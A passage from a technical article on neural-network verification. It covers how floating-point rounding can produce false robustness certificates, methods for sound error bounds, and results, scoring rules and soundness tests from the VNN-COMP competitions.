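- (1 + 2^53) + 1 gives 2^53
- (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives 2^53 + 2

Only the last result is exact. In the other two orders, the exact sum after the first addition is 2^53 + 1, which is halfway between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 and rounds down to 2^53. Adding the second 1 gives the same sum, which rounds down again.

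This sum can produce both kinds of error. A verifier that adds in the first order may wrongly conclude that the sum is at most 2^53. A verifier that adds in the third order gets the true sum, but a program that adds in the first order returns a different value.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier can avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but this is slow. Katz and colleagues note that exact arithmetic usually takes at least ten times as long as floating point, and that Reluplex may need millions of pivots on a large network. They compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while two of the solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the solvers' use of exact arithmetic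 and partly to their lack of direct support for ReLUs.

Reluplex uses 64-bit arithmetic and monitors the error. After every 5,000 pivots, it substitutes the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, calculates what the basic variables should be, and adds up the differences from their stored values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its tableau from the original equations, which takes only a short series of pivots. Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

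This check makes large errors less likely, but a branch can end in UNSAT between two checks. Small errors can also matter, because rounding might produce a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 10⁻⁹ at a leaf, though it is unlikely to produce one as large as 0 ≥ 1/4.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and others, 2021) show that rounding errors can make complete verifiers issue false robustness certificates. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) reports that several leading verifiers still gave unsound results in preliminary tests on a benchmark from the 2025 competition.

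The standard repair is outward rounding, in which the verifier keeps an interval for each value and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. For (2^53 + 1) + 1, the first addition gives the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the second gives 2^53 to 2^53 + 4. This interval is wider than it needs to be, but it contains the exact sum, 2^53 + 2.

Outward rounding requires control over the rounding direction, which is not always available. PyRAT has this control on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that does not let a program choose the direction, so Tsao and Talbot say that this version lacks the guarantee. Other tools round outward on GPUs, but only while propagating bounds. To become complete, such tools typically call a mixed-integer solver, which may reintroduce unsound rounding.

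Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, uses outward rounding throughout. It repeatedly narrows each variable's interval using the network's equations and splits the region. To make the search stop, JET sets aside any undecided box narrower than 10⁻⁶, so it can end with the answer "unknown". It gives up a guaranteed verdict on every query to stay sound. Its constraints describe the network over the real numbers, so an UNSAT answer does not establish anything definite about a program that rounds.

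### Rounding in the deployed network

The running example is immune to this second problem. If x is a floating-point number, then the machine computes −x, both ReLUs and the final subtraction exactly. But the same function can come from a different network:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 1, for x in [−1, 1].

Since x + 1 is never negative here, y = x over the real numbers, and the query y > x is UNSAT. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. With x = 3 · 2⁻²⁵, which is about 0.00000009, x + 1 therefore rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The program then returns y = 2⁻²³, or 4 · 2⁻²⁵, which is greater than x, so it violates the property y ≤ x even though the property holds over the real numbers.

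A stronger proof system would not help. A strongly complete one would derive y = x from the network's equations, but the program violates that equation too.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Over the real numbers, y can lie between 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻²⁹, but the program never returns a value in that range because its positive outputs are multiples of 2⁻²³. A SAT answer for that range would therefore be false for the program, and running the program on the reported input would expose the error.

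Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-arithmetic output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can return, even if the order of operations varies between runs. Interval methods with outward rounding are theoretically sound.

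Interval bounds computed with outward rounding also contain the result of a particular program if the interval method performs the same operations in the same order and format, because rounding to the nearest number never goes below rounding down or above rounding up. If the order or format differs, the bounds can miss the program's result. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, outward rounding in 64-bit arithmetic gives the single value 2^53 + 2, but a program that adds the numbers in either of the other orders gets 2^53. Similarly, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a 64-bit verifier can prove that the expression equals 1 while the deployed 32-bit program returns 0.

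Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a difference in numerical precision or in the order of operations. The order can change when a network moves from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Szász concludes that no existing verifier is sound for floating-point execution, and that a network must be verified together with the environment it will run in. Because these networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the experiments show that false certificates are possible, but not how common they are for networks that nobody has tampered with.

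*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined ordinary trained networks. It tested a robustness certifier by James Tobler and others that calculates with exact fractions and has a correctness proof, so rounding inside the certifier could not cause false certificates. The certifier tends to underestimate robustness, but not by enough to offset the rounding in the network. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers in each of three floating-point formats (16, 32 and 64 bits), and confirmed them in exact arithmetic.

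For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates concerned input changes far too small to matter in practice. False certificates at meaningful distances were easier to find in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also altered the three networks by adding biases of one to four million in one layer and cancelling them in the next. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and here they were large enough to refute the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images at the distances normally used for these tasks.

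### Verifying the code

Verifying the program itself requires a detailed description of its operations, including the order of additions. A network file in ONNX, the usual exchange format, doesn't specify that order, and declaring all numbers to be 32-bit, as VNN-LIB 2.0 allows, doesn't settle it either. The source code specifies it, and general software verifiers can analyze the code's floating-point operations bit by bit.

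Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs. The programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each states a property whose truth Manino and colleagues knew in advance, in some cases because they had built the program to satisfy or violate it and in others because they had tried every input. (A single 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion values.)

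One of the properties concerns SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it sometimes does:

- For x = 15, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375.
- For x ≈ 15.00000286, the denominator should be about 16.00000286. The nearest 32-bit numbers are equally far away, and the machine rounds up to about 16.00000381. The result is about 0.93749994.

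A verifier that treats SoftSign as a function on real numbers would declare the property true.

On average, the software verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, leaving about 86% without a verdict. More than a fifth of the verdicts they gave were therefore wrong. Manino and colleagues add that the results varied widely between tools, and that the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

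One possible reason was the mathematical library, which C programs call for functions such as tanh. The exact results depend on the library's implementation, so a verifier without access to it cannot determine them. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference. They also ran versions of one of the tools, ESBMC, going back to 2018, and found that newer versions were not always better than older ones. Most of the tools, however, had improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier release of the benchmark.

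These tools check the property that matters for the deployed program, at least if the compiler and hardware follow the code. For now, they rarely reach a verdict on a whole network, and their verdicts are not reliable enough to override those of a specialised verifier.

### Adding an error margin to the property

A verifier can also keep reasoning about real numbers and allow for rounding error. In the network y = ReLU(x + 1) − 1, only the addition of 1 can round, and it changes the output by at most 2⁻²⁴. If y ≤ x + 1/4 − 2⁻²⁴ holds over the real numbers, then y ≤ x + 1/4 holds for the floating-point program. The difficulty is finding an error bound that is small enough to be useful for a network with many layers.

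Murray does this for robustness. Let m_j(x) be the margin at input x, the amount by which the output for the predicted label exceeds the output for another label j. If m_j has Lipschitz constant L_j, moving the input by a Euclidean distance ε changes the margin by at most L_j · ε. Over the real numbers, the label therefore cannot change within distance ε if m_j(x) > L_j · ε for every j.

With rounding, the condition for each j becomes

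m̂_j(x) − L_j · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m̂_j is the margin of the program's outputs. E₁ is a bound on the error in that margin at x, and E₂ is a bound on the error at every input within distance ε. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact function. The proof starts from the program's margin at some nearby input x′ and moves to the exact margin at x′, which costs E₂. It then moves to the exact margin at x, which costs L_j · ε, and finally to the program's margin at x, which costs E₁.

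Murray calculates the errors layer by layer. If the values entering a layer have an error of at most D, the values leaving it have an error of at most αD + β, where α is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error and β is the rounding error that the layer adds. Murray also checks that no value can become too large for the format.

Each layer consists mainly of weighted sums, and the bound on their rounding error holds for any order of addition. Checking each order separately would be impractical, since even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. For a plain sum with k additions, the error is at most (1 + u)^k − 1 times the sum of the absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format and 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For 1, 1 and 2^53 in the 64-bit format, the bound is just over 2, and the two orders that add a 1 to 2^53 first give an error of exactly 2.

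If E stands for E₁ + E₂, the largest distance that the certifier can guarantee falls from about m_j/L_j to about (m_j − E)/L_j, a loss of roughly E/L_j. Murray measures the cost differently, as the share of test inputs that still receive a certificate at a fixed distance:

| Task | Distance | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
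| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

All of these networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and replaced some worst-case estimates with the measured values. Measuring is possible before deployment, when there is time to run the network twice.

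The large loss on photographs comes from the length of the input vectors, not the size of the network. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers and lost only about one percentage point. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector. For photographs, that length is about 207 times the distance to be certified, compared with 35 times for the characters. On average, the rounding allowance for photographs was 1.09 times the allowance for the input change, so the loss in distance was roughly as large as the distance of 0.141.

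The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It lost no certificates by accounting for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but it issued none in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding matters most.

Murray also had to handle rounding inside the certifier. Tobler and others avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the photograph network. Murray does the slowest step in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its error, and the same calculation then takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network. The theory has been checked in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it has not.

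For comparison, Murray ran ERAN, an older verifier that adds an error term for each operation. On photographs, the share of test images that ERAN certified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.26% in exact arithmetic to 0.02% in ERAN's 32-bit setting. On digits, it fell from 97.09% to 90.46%. The share for Murray's method on photographs fell from 35.95% to 27.52% with the partly measured version. Murray attributes ERAN's drop to its error terms, which multiply as they pass through the network. The comparison is not entirely even, since the networks had been trained for certificates of Murray's type, although ERAN had the easier task of certifying a smaller region around each image.

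Murray counts ERAN among the few verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution, which contradicts Szász's claim that there are none. The disagreement may be partly about which executions a verifier has to cover. Murray's own theorem assumes standard rounding and ReLU-like activations that don't round, and Murray accepts that special hardware routines can undermine any verifier that assumes a different arithmetic. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, also departs from the standard by replacing extremely small numbers with 0 in its 32-bit and 64-bit calculations. Murray therefore ran the tests without TensorFlow, and shows how to enlarge the error terms to cover this behaviour.

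### Rounding errors as constraints

Rounding can also become part of the query. For the network above, we introduce a variable e for the error in the addition and write

y = ReLU(x + 1 + e) − 1, with −2⁻²⁴ ≤ e ≤ 2⁻²⁴.

Every run of the program satisfies these constraints for some value of e. If the constraints and the negated property have no common solution, the program has no counterexample. The new constraints are linear, so case splits and linear combination are still refutation-complete for the enlarged query.

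FMIPVerify, which Shifu Yang and others presented in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), belongs to this family. Murray describes it as a mixed-integer program that encloses the rounded values in real intervals, so it approximates floating-point arithmetic rather than encoding it exactly. Its tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

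A complete verifier that solves such a query is complete only for the enlarged constraints. For example, the program satisfies the property that y never lies between 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻²⁹, but the enlarged query has the solution x = y = 2⁻³⁰ with e = 0. The verifier therefore correctly answers SAT, and the property remains unproved. An exact encoding would avoid this because it would allow only the rounding errors that actually occur. Exact queries are decidable in principle, but the results of the software verifiers show that deciding them in practice is still far off.

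Refutation completeness and strong completeness both concern only what follows from the premises. When the premises are a network's equations over the real numbers, the deployed program does not satisfy them exactly because it rounds. An UNSAT verdict over the real numbers therefore does not entail UNSAT for the program, even if the proof system is complete in both senses. The verdict carries over to the program if the premises allow for every rounding error the program can make.

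## What competitions and benchmark runs show

Benchmark runs show how much a complete verifier can decide in a limited time, and the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks have one of the longest records of such runs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on these networks, and it left a property about a distant aircraft undecided on four of them. It also failed to decide a seventh property, which they tried on a single network.

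The same networks are still a benchmark in VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the 13 tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. Judging by the order of the queries, PyRAT proved the property about the distant aircraft on all 45 networks in less than 3 seconds each, or about 73 seconds in total, whereas Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for 41 of them. PyRAT's times exclude the 7.5 seconds it needs to start. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so better algorithms explain only part of the improvement.

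In the same ordering, the seventh property is false. Six tools found a counterexample, the fastest in 0.37 seconds. A complete procedure using exact arithmetic would have found one eventually, but a program that tries promising inputs first can find one almost at once.

Proving a property still takes longer than refuting one. The three best tools took between 13 and 18 seconds to prove one true property, and only two others proved it within the time limit.

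### How the competition scores an answer

In VNN-COMP, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. There is no bonus for speed. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the same scoring for 2024 and 2025.

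The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, those that answered "violated" have to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If any counterexample is valid, every "holds" answer counts as wrong; otherwise the "violated" answers do.

A tool called ACT lost 450 points because it reported violations on three of the ACAS Xu queries without a valid counterexample. At least seven other tools answered "holds" on each of these queries.

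A tool can earn full points for answering "holds" without proving it. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and may answer "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. SobolBox earned full points for 204 of them in 2026, including 115 on ACAS Xu.

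The 2026 competition tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance, but this changes the property being checked. For example, the identity network satisfies the property y ≤ x because every input gives y = x. Every input also satisfies the negated property, y > x, within a tolerance of 0.0001. One tool could therefore prove the property while another returned x = 0 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have to count both as correct.

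Under the new rule, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output also satisfies its constraints exactly, the counterexample overrules any "holds" answer. If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools. So a tool can still earn points for a false "violated" answer when the property is nearly violated, as in the example.

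The check uses a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs network files in floating-point arithmetic. Because of rounding, a counterexample can pass the check even though the property is true over the real numbers, as with the network y = ReLU(x + 1) − 1. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a compromise. It makes the verdict on such cases reproducible, but the verdict still depends on the program that runs the network.

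### Solved and unsolved queries in 2026

The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The table lists the tools in order of final score. The last column includes queries from benchmarks that a tool did not enter.

| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | 694 |
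| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 | 642 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 | 1,382 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 | 1,596 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 | 1,325 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 0 | 1,696 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | 1,808 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 10 | 1,805 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 | 1,937 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 | 2,812 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 2,164 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses the method of *Beta-CROWN*. It answered about 94% of the queries.

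Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and call it "vibe-coded". It received no penalties, but for its 1,947 "holds" answers this means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

SuperSimple, a deliberately incomplete verifier, gives a rough idea of how much completeness adds. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, and answers "unknown" if both fail. Its bounds come from the same library as those of α,β-CROWN, so the main difference is that α,β-CROWN goes on to split when the first attempt fails, while SuperSimple stops. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

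The second figure probably exaggerates the value of case splits, because SuperSimple has results on only 17 benchmarks and some benchmarks exclude easy queries. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images on which plain bound propagation succeeds. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a malware benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

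The SAT ReLU benchmark shows the difference between finding counterexamples and proving that none exist most clearly. Its 100 networks encode random sets of three-literal clauses, half of them satisfiable, so the organisers know every answer. Four tools solved all 100. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples and proved none of the 50 UNSAT queries. This fits the theory, in which every SAT query about a ReLU network has a short proof but some UNSAT queries probably don't.

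### What the time limit leaves open

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built a benchmark from image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, 10,000 for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994, or about 5%. The share varied widely between networks, and for two of them the timeouts make it impossible to tell which is more robust:

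| CIFAR-10 network, changes up to 2/255 | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |

If every image that timed out is robust, the wide network is robust on 74.61% of the test images and the standard one on 72.62%, but if none of them are, the standard network is ahead by almost six percentage points. In principle, a complete verifier would determine which network is robust on more images, but 1,000 seconds per image was not enough here.

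Kaulen chose 60 of these properties for the competition, sampling them by how long the first run had taken. That run had timed out on 18 of them. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of the queries allowed only one pixel to change. But it proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain softmax, so the completeness theorem for ReLU networks doesn't cover them.

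### Penalties and disagreements

Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples together with wrong verdicts, so the penalty totals don't show how often a tool wrongly answered "holds". Agate, for example, received 955 penalties, but its developer says a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it returned.

NeuralSAT and nnenum received 140 of their 152 penalties on one benchmark, safeNLP, which tests small networks that classify sentences. No cause is given, but the stricter check on counterexamples may have contributed, since NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. NeuralSAT answered 89% of the safeNLP queries correctly but scored zero because of its 86 penalties. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86 queries, it would have overtaken PyRAT for third place.

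VNN-COMP had eight tools and 12 main benchmarks in 2024 and has grown since, so total scores from different years aren't comparable. α,β-CROWN won in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Other tools' rankings changed over the same years, and NeuralSAT placed eighth, then second, then fourth.

In 2024, Marabou came third, but the α,β-CROWN team found it unsound on the transformer benchmark. Brix and colleagues trace the error to a late step in which Marabou passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi could report that no solution existed when there should have been counterexamples.

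The transformer benchmark can't reliably expose this kind of error because the α,β-CROWN team, which also designed the benchmark, removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. The team warns that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound tools.

This makes one of the 2026 results difficult to judge. ACT answered "holds" on all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got the full score. ACT may use a better method for transformers, but it did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any other benchmark, and nobody has independently confirmed the extra answers. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that they are correct, because the benchmark excludes easy counterexamples.

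### Hidden counterexamples

One way to test a verifier's "holds" answers is to give it queries known to be violated. An ordinary network with a known counterexample is not enough, because most verifiers begin with an attack. If the attack finds the counterexample, the verifier answers correctly without running the code that proves properties.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples from attacks by training networks to give the wrong label at chosen points but classify most other inputs correctly and robustly. Attacks usually improve an input step by step, and little in these networks guides them towards the planted points. The verifier then has to search for a proof, and an answer of "holds" is certainly wrong because a counterexample exists. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and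 vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations.

The α,β-CROWN team entered a smaller version in the 2026 competition, with 60 queries about two ReLU networks. At least 45 of them have a counterexample. The results were:

| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
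| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the planted counterexamples, so they were well hidden from at least one standard method. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck probably found most of theirs by splitting, in which case complete search was useful for SAT queries too. However, α,β-CROWN had an advantage because its team designed the benchmark, although the original proposal was to keep the planted counterexamples secret from verifier developers.

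Even so, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the main competition here, and so lost first place on its own team's benchmark. NeuralSAT's eight penalties are more worrying, but they too could come from invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

PyRAT and CORA missed most of the counterexamples but received no penalty, because they gave no answer on those queries. A sound tool should give no answer when it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in time.

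A test with planted counterexamples can reveal errors, but a tool that passes may still be unsound on other networks. If every correct answer in a benchmark is "violated", requiring tools to supply the counterexample prevents a tool from scoring well by always guessing "violated".

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Some disagreements can arise before the search begins, because two tools read the same file differently. The first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser to translate query files into a form a verifier can use. Each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0 comes with a formal grammar and parsers for use in several programming languages, including Python and C++.

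The old format also couldn't express some properties directly. The running example's property, y ≤ x + 1/4, is one of them because it compares an output with an input. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, had the same problem, so its designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that makes the comparison. The power grid benchmark needed sines and cosines, so its designers built them into the network. In both cases, part of the property became part of the network, and an error in that construction would make verifiers check a different property without detecting the error.

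Version 2.0 allows such comparisons and non-linear operations in the query itself. A query can also refer to several networks, or to the same network several times, so users no longer have to merge two copies by hand to compare their outputs.

All 24 main benchmarks in 2026 came in both the old format and version 2.0, and four additional ones came only in version 2.0. Two of those four are based on ACAS Xu. Judging by its name, one tests whether the networks' outputs always move in a particular direction as an input increases. All 50 of its queries were violated, and four tools found a counterexample for each. The other seems to compare pairs of similar networks. It was harder, and only α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries. Most tools could read most of the new files but used the old version when a file contained something they didn't recognise. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next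 year.

Even when a query is precise, an UNSAT answer to it may be wrong. The competition does not require proof certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Requiring them now would exclude most tools and slow down others. Even with 90 minutes per query, Picid left some ACAS Xu queries unanswered, whereas the three best competition tools needed less than two minutes for each. Certificates would be most useful where only one tool reports a result. However, those tested so far are for networks with piecewise-linear activations, so they couldn't be used to check ACT's answers about transformers.
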